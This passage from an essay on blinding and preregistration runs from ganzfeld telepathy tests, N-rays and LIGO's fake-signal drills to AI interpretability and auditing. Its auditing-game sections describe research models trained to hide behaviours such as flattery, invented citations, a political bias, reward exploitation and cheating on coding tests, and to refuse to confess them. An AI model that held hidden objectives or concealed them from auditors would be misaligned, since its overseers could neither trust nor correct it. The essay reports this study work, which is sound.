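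The French physiologist Charles Richet used such calculations in an 1884 paper on telepathy, about half a century before they became standard in the field, according to Psi Encyclopedia's *Richet's 'La Suggestion Mentale'*. In a 1988 article, the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that telepathy research was one of the places where randomised experiments began. Another was the psychology of the senses, where Charles Sanders Peirce and Joseph Jastrow randomised an experiment on judging weights in 1885. *The origin of randomization*, a history that draws on Hacking, notes that the statistician R. A. Fisher usually gets the credit, and that he was the first to advocate the method systematically.

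Choosing targets at random doesn't help if the subject can see them. Some early printed packs of Rhine's cards were so thin that the symbols showed through the backs in the right light. A subject might also see a card reflected in the experimenter's glasses. A screen prevents both, but an experimenter who knows the card can still give it away by a pause or a change of voice. The experimenter can avoid this by not looking at the card until the subject has guessed.

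Similar leaks turned up decades later in American government-funded experiments on "remote viewing", in which participants tried to describe distant places. *Follow‐up on the U.S. Central Intelligence Agency's (CIA) remote viewing experiments* lists several that critics had identified. In one series the experimenters never used the same target twice, so a participant could work out which kinds of place were less likely to come up again. In another, participants saw the target's map coordinates, and anyone who understood coordinates could estimate the location. The researchers were not always blind, so they could have hinted at the answer without meaning to. The follow-up study allowed targets to repeat, hid the coordinates in envelopes that participants couldn't touch and blinded the researchers too.

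### The ganzfeld procedure

The ganzfeld experiment, which dates from the 1970s, is the best-known attempt to build blinding into a telepathy test. *Ganzfeld* is German for "whole field" and refers to the uniform light and sound that surround the subject. *Stage 2 Registered Report*, a review of more than 40 years of these experiments, describes the usual procedure.

The receiver reclines in an armchair in a soundproofed room. After 5 to 15 minutes of relaxation, the experimenter covers the receiver's eyes with translucent domes, often halves of a ping-pong ball, and shines a red light on them while headphones play steady noise. For the next 15 to 30 minutes the receiver describes aloud whatever comes to mind, and the experimenter records it. In another room, a sender concentrates on a randomly selected picture or film clip. At the end the receiver looks at the target and three decoys and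 picks the one that best fits the experience. Someone with no psychic ability has a 25 per cent chance of being right.

The four-way choice solves a problem in earlier experiments with pictures. Half an hour of dreamy talk about water, movement and something red will fit almost any picture in some way, and a judge who knew the target would find the resemblances. When the judge has four pictures and doesn't know which is right, vague resemblances are as likely to favor a decoy as the target. In a variant Rabeyron describes, the receiver never sees the pictures, and a blind judge compares the recorded words with all four.

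In early versions, fingerprints or a bent corner could still give away the target if the receiver chose from a set containing the same printed picture the sender had held for half an hour. Experimenters therefore prepared duplicate sets. The sender handles a print from one set and the receiver chooses from the other, which contains what *Testing for Questionable Research Practices in a Meta-Analysis* calls an "unhandled copy" of the target.

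A small leak would have been enough to matter. If a fraction $f$ of sessions give the target away and the receiver guesses in the rest, the expected hit rate is

$$f + \frac{1 - f}{4}$$

Rabeyron gives the average reported hit rate as about 33 per cent, and the formula gives that figure when $f$ is about 0.11. A revealing smudge in one of every nine or ten sessions would therefore produce the same hit rate as the telepathy that proponents report. This doesn't show that smudges caused the results, and proponents and sceptics have argued for decades about what did. Statistics alone couldn't have settled the matter, but a second set of prints rules out smudges as an explanation.

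### N-rays and hidden answers in physics

Physicists have also needed blinding. In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist in Nancy, France, announced a new kind of radiation he called N-rays. He detected them by watching for a faint spark or a glowing screen to brighten slightly in a dark room. Dozens of scientists soon reported seeing the effect, but many others could not see it.

The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory at Nancy in 1904. In one demonstration, an aluminium prism was supposed to spread N-rays into a spectrum, and an observer read off the position of each line. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the observer kept reporting the lines in the same places. Wood described this in *Nature*, and interest in N-rays outside France soon collapsed. The observer was also the judge of what he saw, and removing the prism blinded him without his knowledge.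 It also served as a null control, since there could be no spectrum without the prism.

Modern instruments record numbers, which leaves less to the eye, but physicists still have to decide which data to discard and when to stop looking for mistakes. People tend to check an unexpected answer carefully and to accept an expected one. The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter argued in *Nature* in 2015 that other sciences should adopt the remedy used in particle physics and cosmology, known as blind analysis. A computer alters the data so that the analysts can do their work without seeing the answer. In the simplest version it adds a secret constant $\delta$ to every measurement:

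$$y_i' = y_i + \delta$$

The differences between measurements stay the same, so the analysts can still find a faulty detector or a suspicious outlier. But they can't tell whether removing the outlier brings the average closer to the value they expect. Once they settle the analysis, they subtract $\delta$ and report the result, whatever it is.

For a comparison between groups, the computer can hide the groups' names instead. A researcher looking for a "deception" latent could work with activations from transcripts marked only A or B, and choose the layer, the threshold and the exclusions before learning which group was deceptive. A colleague would have to hide the text too, because anyone who reads a transcript can see whether it contains a lie. Someone who hasn't seen the activations would have to make any exclusions that depend on reading the text, such as removing role-play.

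LIGO, the American observatory for gravitational waves, went further and tested its scientists with false signals. A few people had permission to secretly move the detectors' mirrors to imitate a passing wave. Everyone else knew that this might happen but not when. In September 2010 a convincing signal appeared that seemed to come from the direction of Canis Major. The collaboration spent months analysing it and drafted a paper announcing a discovery. In March 2011 its leaders opened a sealed envelope and revealed that the signal was fake.

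This exercise tested the people as well as the software. It showed that the collaboration could recognise a real signal if one came, and it gave everyone a reason to be careful, since any discovery might turn out to be a drill. The scientists also had to judge whether there was a signal at all, which they could have taken for granted if they had known that a fake was coming.

### Auto-interpretability scoring as a blind test

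The auto-interpretability score from the first section is a blind matching test, structured much like the ganzfeld. The label corresponds to the receiver's description, the passages to the pictures, and the language model that predicts the latent's activity to the blind judge. A label that only sounds profound should score no better than chance, which makes this test much better than having a researcher read ten passages and agree that the label fits.

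Like the ganzfeld, the test can leak information, for example when a label is scored on the passages used to write it. A label that listed the contents of those passages would match them perfectly but predict nothing about new ones. Scoring the label on other passages reliably prevents this only if they come from different documents, because two extracts from the same document may share a theme unrelated to the latent.

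Easy negatives are harder to notice. A negative is a passage on which the latent is inactive, and researchers often draw them at random. Suppose a latent labelled "legal text" is active only on passages about tax law. Suppose one passage in a hundred is legal, and one legal passage in ten is about tax. Given 50 active passages and 50 random inactive ones, the judge will accept all the active passages and wrongly accept, on average, about one random passage in every two runs of the test. Its accuracy is 99.5 per cent. If the negatives are legal passages that aren't about tax, the judge accepts those too, and its accuracy falls to 50 per cent. In actual use, the latent would be inactive on nine in ten of the passages that fit the label.

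A researcher could also make the test harder by adapting the ganzfeld design, showing the judge a latent's passages with four labels, one written for that latent and three decoys written for latents that are active on similar text. The judge would then choose a label as loose as "legal text" little more often than any of the decoys. Ganzfeld experimenters generally want four very different pictures, so that even a weak impression can be enough to pick out the target, but a researcher who doubts a label should want decoys as close to it as possible.

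A label that just names a word can also score highly, because the judge only has to search for that word. As with the latents from randomised networks, such a score is not evidence of a learned concept. Other automatic labels are too loose to help a judge much. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues latents, has two such labels for one latent in the open model Qwen3-32B. One automatic method produced "the impact, the most, the risks". Another, using a different language model, described common function words, especially "the" and forms of "to be". Nearly every English passage contains those words, so the label would hardly help a judge pick out the passages on which the latent is active.

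The labeller and the judge may also have too much in common. If the same language model does both jobs, it may interpret a vague phrase the same way when judging as when writing it, even though a person would read it differently. Using a judge from another developer is an easy partial check, although language models trained on similar text will share many associations.

### Descriptions that could have come from the text

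Some newer methods skip the dictionary and ask a language model to describe activations in words. Anthropic used such a method to describe what Claude Mythos 5.1 registered while cheating or planning. The activations contain a lot of information about the text the model has just read, so the describer might recover that text and comment on it. A fluent comment would look much like a report on the model's thoughts.

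*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested this by comparing how well a describer with access to the activations answered questions against a control, the same model given only the original text. The questions, such as naming the currency of a country mentioned in the text, had been used in earlier research to show that description works. One method, LIT, trains the describer to answer questions about activations. Another, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into a copy of the model that has not had this training.

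With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT got 64 per cent of the answers right and Patchscopes got 38 per cent. The model that had only the text also got 64 per cent. With Ministral 8B, text alone did better than both methods. Li and colleagues then trained a network to reconstruct the text from the activations and had a language model answer from the reconstruction. This matched LIT on most of the tasks. A good score on these questions therefore can't count as evidence that LIT does more than reconstruct the text, though these results don't prove that LIT works that way.

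To separate the two possibilities, Li and colleagues taught the target model facts that the describer couldn't know. They invented people with a home country, a favourite food and so on, and trained the target on their biographies. When the attributes suited the people's names, LIT named the right country 72 per cent of the time. When Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people, its accuracy fell to 3 per cent, and when both names and attributes were pure fantasy, it was zero. The describer was guessing from the names, as a fortune-teller guesses from a client's accent. Given activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, it was more likely to give the answer that suited the name than the one the model had learned.

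The invented facts may have been hard to extract from the activations by any method, which would make the describers' failure weaker evidence against them. In a follow-up with more people and fewer possible answers, Li and colleagues also trained a simple probe on the activations, and it got only 18 to 38 per cent right. A reversed test gave a more worrying result. The describer knew the invented people and the target didn't, so a faithful description should have contained correct answers only by luck, but LIT still named the right food 45 per cent of the time.

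*Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced describers that answer questions about activations, and tested them on information absent from the text, such as a secret word that the target had learned to hide. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) still listed text reconstruction among the reasons such describers are hard to evaluate, along with vagueness and invented claims.

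The clearest reply comes from work on a newer method, the natural language autoencoder. One model, the describer, writes a description of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied a describer to three copies of one model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. The copies all read the same text, but the descriptions differed. A describer that only reconstructed the text would have described all three the same way, so at least some of the information must have come from the activations.

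Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for knowledge that a model has but can't report. They gave the small open model Qwen3-8B some text and asked for the author's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. They then gave it only descriptions of its own activations on a few words of the same text. Qwen did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. However, Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was given only the text and did far better than Qwen did with either the text or the descriptions. The descriptions brought out something that Qwen couldn't otherwise report, but an auditor with a stronger model could have learned more by having it read the text.

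Their other tests come closer to what a safety auditor needs to know. In one, Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the right answer, then a final question with the square beside a wrong one. When Qwen got it wrong, they removed the square and asked again to find out whether the square had caused the error. A judge then tried to work out whether it had, using only the description. Performance improved early in training, but neither longer training nor several improvements to the method raised it further. Bazzani and Mossing also cite related work in which descriptions of activations were no better than the transcript for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

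*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) likewise reports descriptions that draw on the describer's own processing instead of the monitored model's. A reader can't tell which source a given sentence came from. Before relying on a description as evidence about a model's intentions, an auditor should therefore give only the transcript to an equally capable judge and see whether it reaches the same conclusion.

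### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another group, blind to what the flaw is, tries to find it. The organisers know the flaw, so they can score the answer. In a 2025 game that Samuel Marks and colleagues organised, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective, which was connected with exploiting its training reward. This was encouraging, but four teams are too few to show which of their tools helped, and people who know the answer can't play the same game again.

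In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with a language model that could repeat the audit thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from sample conversations and others from documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained every version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any guess was right.

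With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tools, which used a second language model to write many varied prompts, raised success to between 52 and 58 per cent. Tools for examining the network's internals did less well. They raised success from 40 to 47 per cent on average on the easiest kind of target, but reduced it by nearly four percentage points on targets with the stronger training against confession. SAEs gave little benefit overall.

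Some of the failures resemble apophenia. One tool pushed the model's activations in the direction of honesty. The model then often claimed to have faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted time pursuing them. Its success rate with this tool fell to 22 per cent. In another case, SAE latents about the input and output format of programming problems pointed the investigator towards the real flaw, cheating on programming tests. But it asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the flaw.

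SAEs did have one notable success. On a model biased against AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 8 of 16 runs when it could see latents about governance and criticism of government, up from 1 of 16. But this was one of 12 models that Sheshadri and colleagues had used while developing their tools, so the result may overstate how well SAEs work, even though the investigator was blind. Two methods of generating prompts also found the bias in 15 of 16 runs, without using the network's internals.

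The investigator in this game knew that every model had a planted behaviour, so it never had to conclude that there was nothing to find. LIGO's exercise avoided this limitation. Ten guesses also leave room for lucky hits, especially on a common fault such as flattery. A fairer game would include some untouched models, without telling the investigator how many, and would count false alarms. In a real audit, the auditor doesn't know whether the model has a hidden flaw, so a tool that always reports one is of little use.

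### How natural is a planted answer?

Researchers can also plant a known circuit in a network. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Because the program specifies which component does what, a researcher can run a circuit search on the network and count the components the search finds, misses and wrongly includes. Someone who doesn't know the program can also try to work it out from the network, which tests the interpretation as well as the search.

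Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and they contain little except the planted program, so a method might succeed on them and fail on a language model. InterpBench, a 2024 collection by Rohan Gupta and colleagues, is meant to narrow this gap. Its networks learn by ordinary gradient descent, but they are also trained so that swapping an activation between two runs changes the output just as the planted circuit implies, and components outside the circuit have no effect. The resulting weights look more like those of a normal network, although a normal network isn't trained to keep its circuits separate.

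Planted behaviours have a similar problem. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that teaching a model one narrow habit changes a small and fairly readable part of its activations, whereas a flaw that developed gradually over months of general training might leave no such trace. Averaged over all the tools they tested, success ranged from 51 per cent on the easiest kind of target to 22 per cent on the hardest, depending on the training method, and nobody knows which kind a natural flaw would most resemble. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool's advantage on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

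*How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a planted model should reliably show the target behaviour and remain about as capable as the original. It also compares what earlier studies measured, including whether the planted model's activations still look natural. For the model in the 2025 auditing game, it lists only the rate of the target behaviour. A model that has become odd in other ways might be easy to fault for reasons unrelated to its hidden objective.

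For that reason, a tool's failure on a planted case is more informative than its success. If a tool misses a planted flaw even when the model has readable traces and the auditor knows there is something to find, there is little reason to trust it when it finds nothing in a new model.

### Who decided that neurons are understandable?

In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had been wrong to give up on individual neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles". He estimated that roughly 90 per cent of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He recalls that a 2023 project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

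The estimate comes from what Cammarata calls "preliminary audits", and he says it depends on how weak an activation one counts and what one treats as a single thing. The second choice matters most here. He describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which he sees as one job with offshoots. A neuron associated with the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated jobs until a closer look suggested that it often predicts the word "boat".

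Both explanations are plausible, and Cammarata has watched some neurons develop during training, which is better evidence than reading examples. But a judge who expects the parts of a neuron to be related and keeps looking for a relation will usually find one. Bolukbasi's annotators did so even for random directions.

A blind test could measure how much this matters. Researchers would collect groups of passages that activate one neuron and mix them with counterfeit groups, each made from passages for two unrelated neurons. Judges who didn't know which were which would decide whether each group represented one job. Cammarata's figure would be impressive if they accepted 90 per cent of the real groups and 10 per cent of the counterfeits, but if they accepted 70 per cent of the counterfeits, it would mostly reflect the judges' tendency to see one job even where there wasn't one.

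*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, relied less on human opinion. Language-model agents experimented on neurons in a related Qwen model and wrote descriptions, which a judge model then used to predict whether a neuron would be active on a passage. The judge was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text, which is easy to rule out. If a neuron is strongly active on one passage in a hundred, and the judge misclassifies 5 per cent of both active and inactive passages, then out of 100,000 ordinary passages it would correctly pick out 950 and wrongly pick out 4,950. Only 16 per cent of its selections would be right.

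Two of their other tests are harder to pass with a vague description. In one, the judge had to predict a neuron's activity word by word. Tigges and colleagues then removed the neuron and put the predicted values in its place, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage to the model's predictions, at least where the neuron was strongly active. In the other, a model used the description to write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. This is good evidence that the description captures something the neuron responds to, but it doesn't show that the description is complete, because a neuron that responds to two things would respond just as strongly to text written for one of them.

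At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This finding concerns only the neuron's output, not the inputs that activate it. One of their neurons promotes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It counts as consistent because the output is the same, even though the inputs have nothing in common. An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention "John". The 1 per cent figure also depends on a judgement about which concepts are unrelated, so counterfeit pairs would be a useful check on that judgement too.

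*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses neurons to detect harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons by their descriptions and effects, and they usually did better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This test avoids the question of what counts as one concept, because it measures only whether the neurons pick out harmful text.

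Tigges and colleagues had reported that their model could lose its weakest neuron activations, about 92 per cent of the total, with only a 2.9 per cent rise in its prediction error. inneratom-ai (2026) raised another doubt in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which repeated this test on 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but more neurons in total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if each neuron had a clear description, a person might still be unable to follow what thousands of them do together.

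testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, brought the argument back to the choice of text. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate what a model will do in situations that nobody has tried, and a description tested on ordinary text may not hold there. Blind judges can't help with this, because they see only the passages that someone has chosen to show them.

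## Preregistration and what it changed

A study with blind judges can still be biased if the researcher chose the passages, measure and threshold after seeing some of the results. Preregistration limits that choice. The researcher puts the hypotheses and planned analysis in a dated public record before seeing the data, so readers can later compare the article with the plan.

### What a plan has to settle

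The plan has to name the hypothesis and its direction, the sample size, the outcome measure, the rules for excluding data, the statistical test and the result that will count as a failure. If it omits any of these, the researcher can still choose that item after seeing the results. A researcher who fixed everything except the sample size, for example, could add people whenever the first test failed.

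It also matters who checks the plan and what can happen to a disappointing result.

| Where the plan goes | Who checks it beforehand | What can happen to a disappointing result |
|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed registry | Nobody | The researcher can leave it unpublished, and may be able to hide the plan |
| Managed registry | The registry's staff | The researcher can leave it unpublished, but the plan stays public and readers can see that a result is missing |
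| Registered report | A journal's reviewers | The journal has already agreed to publish it |

Most psychologists who preregister use large registries such as the Open Science Framework, which leave researchers to police themselves. In *Study preregistration*, Wiseman and Watt (2026) describe a managed registry that the Koestler Parapsychology Unit at the University of Edinburgh has run since 2012. Researchers declare whether a study is exploratory (looking for hypotheses) or confirmatory (testing one). For a confirmatory study they must also state how they will exclude data, whether each test is one- or two-sided and what evidence they will accept. The administrators have asked for changes to almost every submission. Once testing starts, nobody can alter or withdraw the plan.

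### Fewer successes in parapsychology

Parapsychologists tried an early form of the registered report long before psychologists did. In 1974 Martin Johnson, a professor of parapsychology at Utrecht, proposed that experimenters write their article first, leaving only the results blank, and begin the experiment once an editor had promised to publish the article. He and his colleague Sybo Schouten founded the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which invited such submissions from 1976 to 1992. In 2013, *Cortex* became the first psychology journal to adopt registered reports.

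*Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) compared 25 of the journal's registered papers with 35 unregistered ones. An assistant removed the front pages, which carried the registration notice, so that the two people counting hypotheses wouldn't know which papers were registered. In the registered papers, 11 of 131 hypotheses were significant (8.4 per cent), compared with 66 of 232 in the others (28.4 per cent). Chance alone should produce about 5 per cent, and the rate in the registered papers was within the margin of error of that. Neither the type of psi nor the date of publication explained the difference. The journal doesn't seem to have kept the original plans, so nobody can check how closely the experimenters followed them.

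Wiseman and Watt found a similar gap for the Koestler registry. Researchers had posted results for 38 confirmatory studies, which supported 16 of 100 hypotheses. Unregistered papers from the same journals and years supported 95 of 204 hypotheses, or 46.6 per cent.

Nobody assigned researchers at random to register, and Wiseman and Watt acknowledge that the two groups may differ in statistical power, quality of method and opportunities for fraud. Watt also runs the registry. The pair took the number of hypotheses from the plan for registered studies and from the article for the others, so they must have known which group each study belonged to. An article can leave out a hypothesis that failed, which raises its success rate. Preregistration exists to expose such omissions, so some of the gap may come from more complete counting of hypotheses rather than a change in how researchers ran their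 experiments.

Even 16 per cent is well above the 5 per cent expected by chance. Eight more confirmatory studies had yet to report, and researchers had abandoned another five. If all 13 had failed on every hypothesis, the rate would still have been about 12 per cent. Wiseman and Watt point out that a registered experiment can still suffer from sensory leakage or poor randomisation, though believers may attribute the excess to psi.

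### The psychology study that found no difference

Wiseman and Watt also list four comparisons from mainstream psychology, by Schäfer and Schwarz, Scheel and colleagues, Toth and colleagues, and van den Akker and colleagues. The comparisons use slightly different measures, so the gap within each row is more informative than the differences between rows.

| Comparison | Kind of preregistration | Positive results with it | Positive results without it |
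|---|---|---|---|
| Wiseman and colleagues, 2019 | Early registered reports | 8.4% | 28.4% |
| Wiseman and Watt, 2026 | Managed registry | 16% | 46.6% |
| Scheel and colleagues, 2021 | Registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues, 2021 | Includes registered reports | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz, 2019 | Includes registered reports | 64% | 79% |
| Van den Akker and colleagues, 2024 | Registries only | About 68% | About 68% |

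Van den Akker and colleagues looked only at studies registered without a journal's review, and found no difference. Wiseman and Watt suggest that registries reduce false positives only when somebody scrutinises the plans. This is plausible, but Van den Akker and colleagues compared only published papers, so they would have missed any registered study that failed and never appeared in print, whereas the Koestler figures could include results that researchers posted on the registry without publishing an article.

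Preregistration has had similarly mixed results in medicine. Wiseman and colleagues cite a review of large heart disease trials in which 57 per cent reported a significant benefit before registration became compulsory in 2000, and 8 per cent did afterwards. But Wiseman and Watt note that in about a third of preregistered trials, the main outcome in the article differs from the one in the plan, so a plan protects readers only if somebody checks the article against it.

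Advocates have also claimed that preregistration protects researchers from hindsight bias, the feeling that they expected a result all along. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, reports a 2026 test of this by Hartmut Blank and colleagues. Among 351 conference poster presenters, those who had preregistered found their results about as expected as the others did (r = −0.01). If preregistration helps, it is probably because it leaves a record for other people.

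### A confirmed effect that disappeared

*Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025) reports three internet tests of Bem's two-curtain guessing experiment, with 26,483 participants and 420,472 trials with erotic pictures. The team took the procedure from the Transparent Psi Project, an earlier replication that believers and sceptics had designed together. As a null control, they repeated the experiment with a random number generator making the guesses. In some trials of the first study, they left the screen grey after a correct guess to test whether the pictures made a difference.

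The replication in Study 1 failed by the terms of its plan, which predicted a score above 50 per cent. Participants scored 49.48 per cent in the standard version, and one of the planned Bayesian tests favoured chance by 159 to 1.

The team then noticed how low the score was. A test that allowed for an effect in either direction gave p = 0.042. The plan had ruled out exploratory analyses, but the data were public and the team expected other people to run them anyway. The team disclosed the deviation and decided to publish an exploratory finding only alongside a new preregistered test of that finding.

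| Test | Trials | Score | p-value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, as planned | 37,836 | 49.48% | 0.979 | Preregistered, above 50% only |
| Study 1, second look | 37,836 | 49.48% | 0.042 | Exploratory, either direction |
| Study 2 | 127,000 | 49.65% | 0.013 | Preregistered, either direction |
| Study 3 | 217,800 | 50.07% | 0.496 | Preregistered, either direction |

Study 2 was large enough to have a better than 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size seen in Study 1. Participants again scored below chance with erotic pictures, and their scores with neutral ones did not differ significantly from chance. The random number generator produced nothing unusual. The team had found an effect by exploring, written it down as a hypothesis and confirmed it in a much larger experiment, which is rare in parapsychology. If the team had stopped there, it could have published a preregistered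 replication with a sophisticated control. But the effect disappeared in Study 3, which was larger still.

Walleczek and colleagues think a false positive is the more plausible explanation, but they leave the cause open and call the result an "unidentified laboratory phenomenon". The control runs make a permanent software fault unlikely. A temporary fault is harder to rule out, because in Studies 1 and 2 the team did the control runs of the random number generator after the participants had finished. In Study 3, the team did the control runs at the same time as the participants' runs.

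### What one preregistered success is worth

One way to measure the worth of a result is to ask how much more probable it would be if the effect were real than if there were only chance. Let $z$ be the observed departure from 50 per cent, in standard errors, and let $\mu$ be the departure expected if the effect is real. The ratio of the two probabilities is

$$\frac{P(z \mid \text{effect})}{P(z \mid \text{chance})} = e^{z\mu - \mu^2/2}$$

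For Study 2, $z$ was −2.50. If the effect from Study 1 was real, $\mu$ should have been −3.71, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 11 to 1 in favour of the effect. Someone who had given this reversed effect a one in a thousand chance should have raised that to about one in a hundred, and someone who had started at even odds should have raised it to 92 per cent. A single preregistered success can therefore strongly support a plausible idea but still leave a far-fetched one unlikely. When a researcher picks a latent from 65,536 candidates, its label may also start with long odds against it.

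In Study 3, $z$ was 0.65, and the team had planned for an effect that would give $\mu = -3.64$. The ratio is about 8,000 to 1 against an effect of that size, which easily outweighs the evidence from Study 2. The evidence against a smaller effect is weaker, with a ratio of only about 7 to 1 against a true score of 49.85 per cent. Pooling the standard sessions of all three studies gives 49.87 per cent, and luck would produce a departure from 50 per cent at least that large about one time in nine.

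The registered hypothesis was also broad. Bem had claimed that people could find the erotic pictures, but Study 2 counted as a success if they found them either too often or too rarely to be chance. Walleczek and colleagues mention that a believer might call the low scores "precognitive avoidance". This is psi-missing again, though this time the team had registered it in advance. A stricter plan would have predicted a score below 50 per cent and treated a high score as a failure.

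### A careful plan for a poor measurement

The statistician Andrew Gelman explained in *Why I'm not participating in the Transparent Psi Project* that he declined an invitation to help design the project because he thought preregistration could not make up for noisy measurements and vague theories. He imagined an enormous study that finds an effect of 0.003 with a standard error of 0.001. With other people, or in another setting, the effect might be −0.002 or 0.001. Each result could be statistically sound without anyone learning much, because small differences between the experiments would matter as much as the effect being studied.

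Zoltan Kekecs, who had invited him, replied that a larger sample could deal with a small effect. He also argued that guessing the output of a random number generator is so simple a task that, without psi, only questionable research practices could raise the score. Kekecs has a good case for this task, because everyone agrees on what counts as a hit. Interpretability researchers seldom have such a clear measure. The loose label "legal text" in the earlier example would pass almost any preregistered threshold if it were tested against easy passages.

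*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) shows how a numerical threshold can become meaningless. Before analysing a very small transformer (about 104,000 parameters) that keeps track of nested brackets, McCann set four criteria that an explanation of the network had to meet.

| What the bar compares | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation's output and the network's (a measure of divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 |
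| The explanation's weights and the network's (mean squared difference) | Below 0.001 | 0 |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching a component (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 |
| Predicted and measured effects of removing a component (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 |

McCann says plainly that the three bars with impressive results were trivial. The "explanation" was the trained network itself with notes on what each part did, so its weights could not differ from the network's. The predicted effects of patching and removal had to equal the measured effects, apart from rounding, because of a mathematical identity. Only the first bar was a real test, and the explanation narrowly missed it.

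The original plan was harder to satisfy. McCann had planned to build the explanation from a short program using Tracr, the compiler described earlier, and to predict the effects of patching with an approximation that needed less compute. Tracr was unavailable, and the approximation failed badly, with correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five networks. McCann gave reasons for replacing both, but together the replacements made three of the bars impossible to fail. The article lists only one deviation from the plan, a change in the training penalty. By a stricter count there were at least four, including the two replacements and a tenfold cut in the number of test samples.

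The preregistered thresholds became useful when McCann applied the explanation to four more networks that had learned the same task from different random starts. Three matched the explanation's output closely enough, but all four fell short on weights and component effects, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69. Without a threshold, someone might have called 0.69 partial support. McCann looked for the cause and found that the networks held similar information along different axes. An SAE trained on one network reconstructed another's activations less accurately than guessing the average would. After McCann rotated the second network's activations to line up with the first's, the SAE explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variance. A similar correction worked on nine copies of Pythia-70M.

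### Looking before registering

Preregistration is easier to get around in interpretability than in psychology, where the data don't exist until the participants arrive. Interpretability researchers often work with a public model and saved transcripts, and an experiment may take minutes. They can run it, see the result and then register a "prediction", knowing that the same code will give the same answer again.

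Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions of an experiment and report one. The paper responds to the economist John Horton and colleagues, who have questioned whether preregistration is useful for experiments on language models that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. The results ranged from strong anchoring to its opposite, depending on the model, the prompt and the handling of outliers.

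Vaccaro's template requires the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the sampling settings, and the rules for retries and refusals. If a language model scores the answers, the plan must include its version and prompt too. Researchers must also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried. Vaccaro concedes that people can lie about this. Still, lying is riskier for a researcher than saying nothing. When an honest researcher lists fifteen earlier prompts, readers have a reason to expect a smaller effect next time.

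In 2020 and 2021, workshops at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS tried a version of the registered report, in which reviewers judged proposals before the authors had results. Since then, some AI researchers have adopted other parts of the practice on their own. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) marks each analysis as preregistered, exploratory, a pilot, or a late addition whose interpretation the researchers fixed before running it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which examines shortcuts in the data used to score labels, lists its departures from the plan. In one, the researchers discarded a set of passages before scoring any, because the peaks of activity clustered at the ends. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) preserves seven versions of its plan. The sixth came after an early result, but it changed only the rules for later experiments and kept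 the verdict on that result.

Some of these preregistered studies produced unwelcome results. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) predicted that a geometric property of Google's Gemma model would be stronger where SAE features were active, and found the reverse. In *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), the researchers wrote a conclusion for each possible outcome in advance. All three of their first-stage tests failed, and they reported the conclusions they had prepared for failure. These cases don't show that preregistration caused the researchers' candour, since careful researchers may be more likely to preregister.

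None of this proves that a researcher hadn't looked first. Four further measures make it harder.

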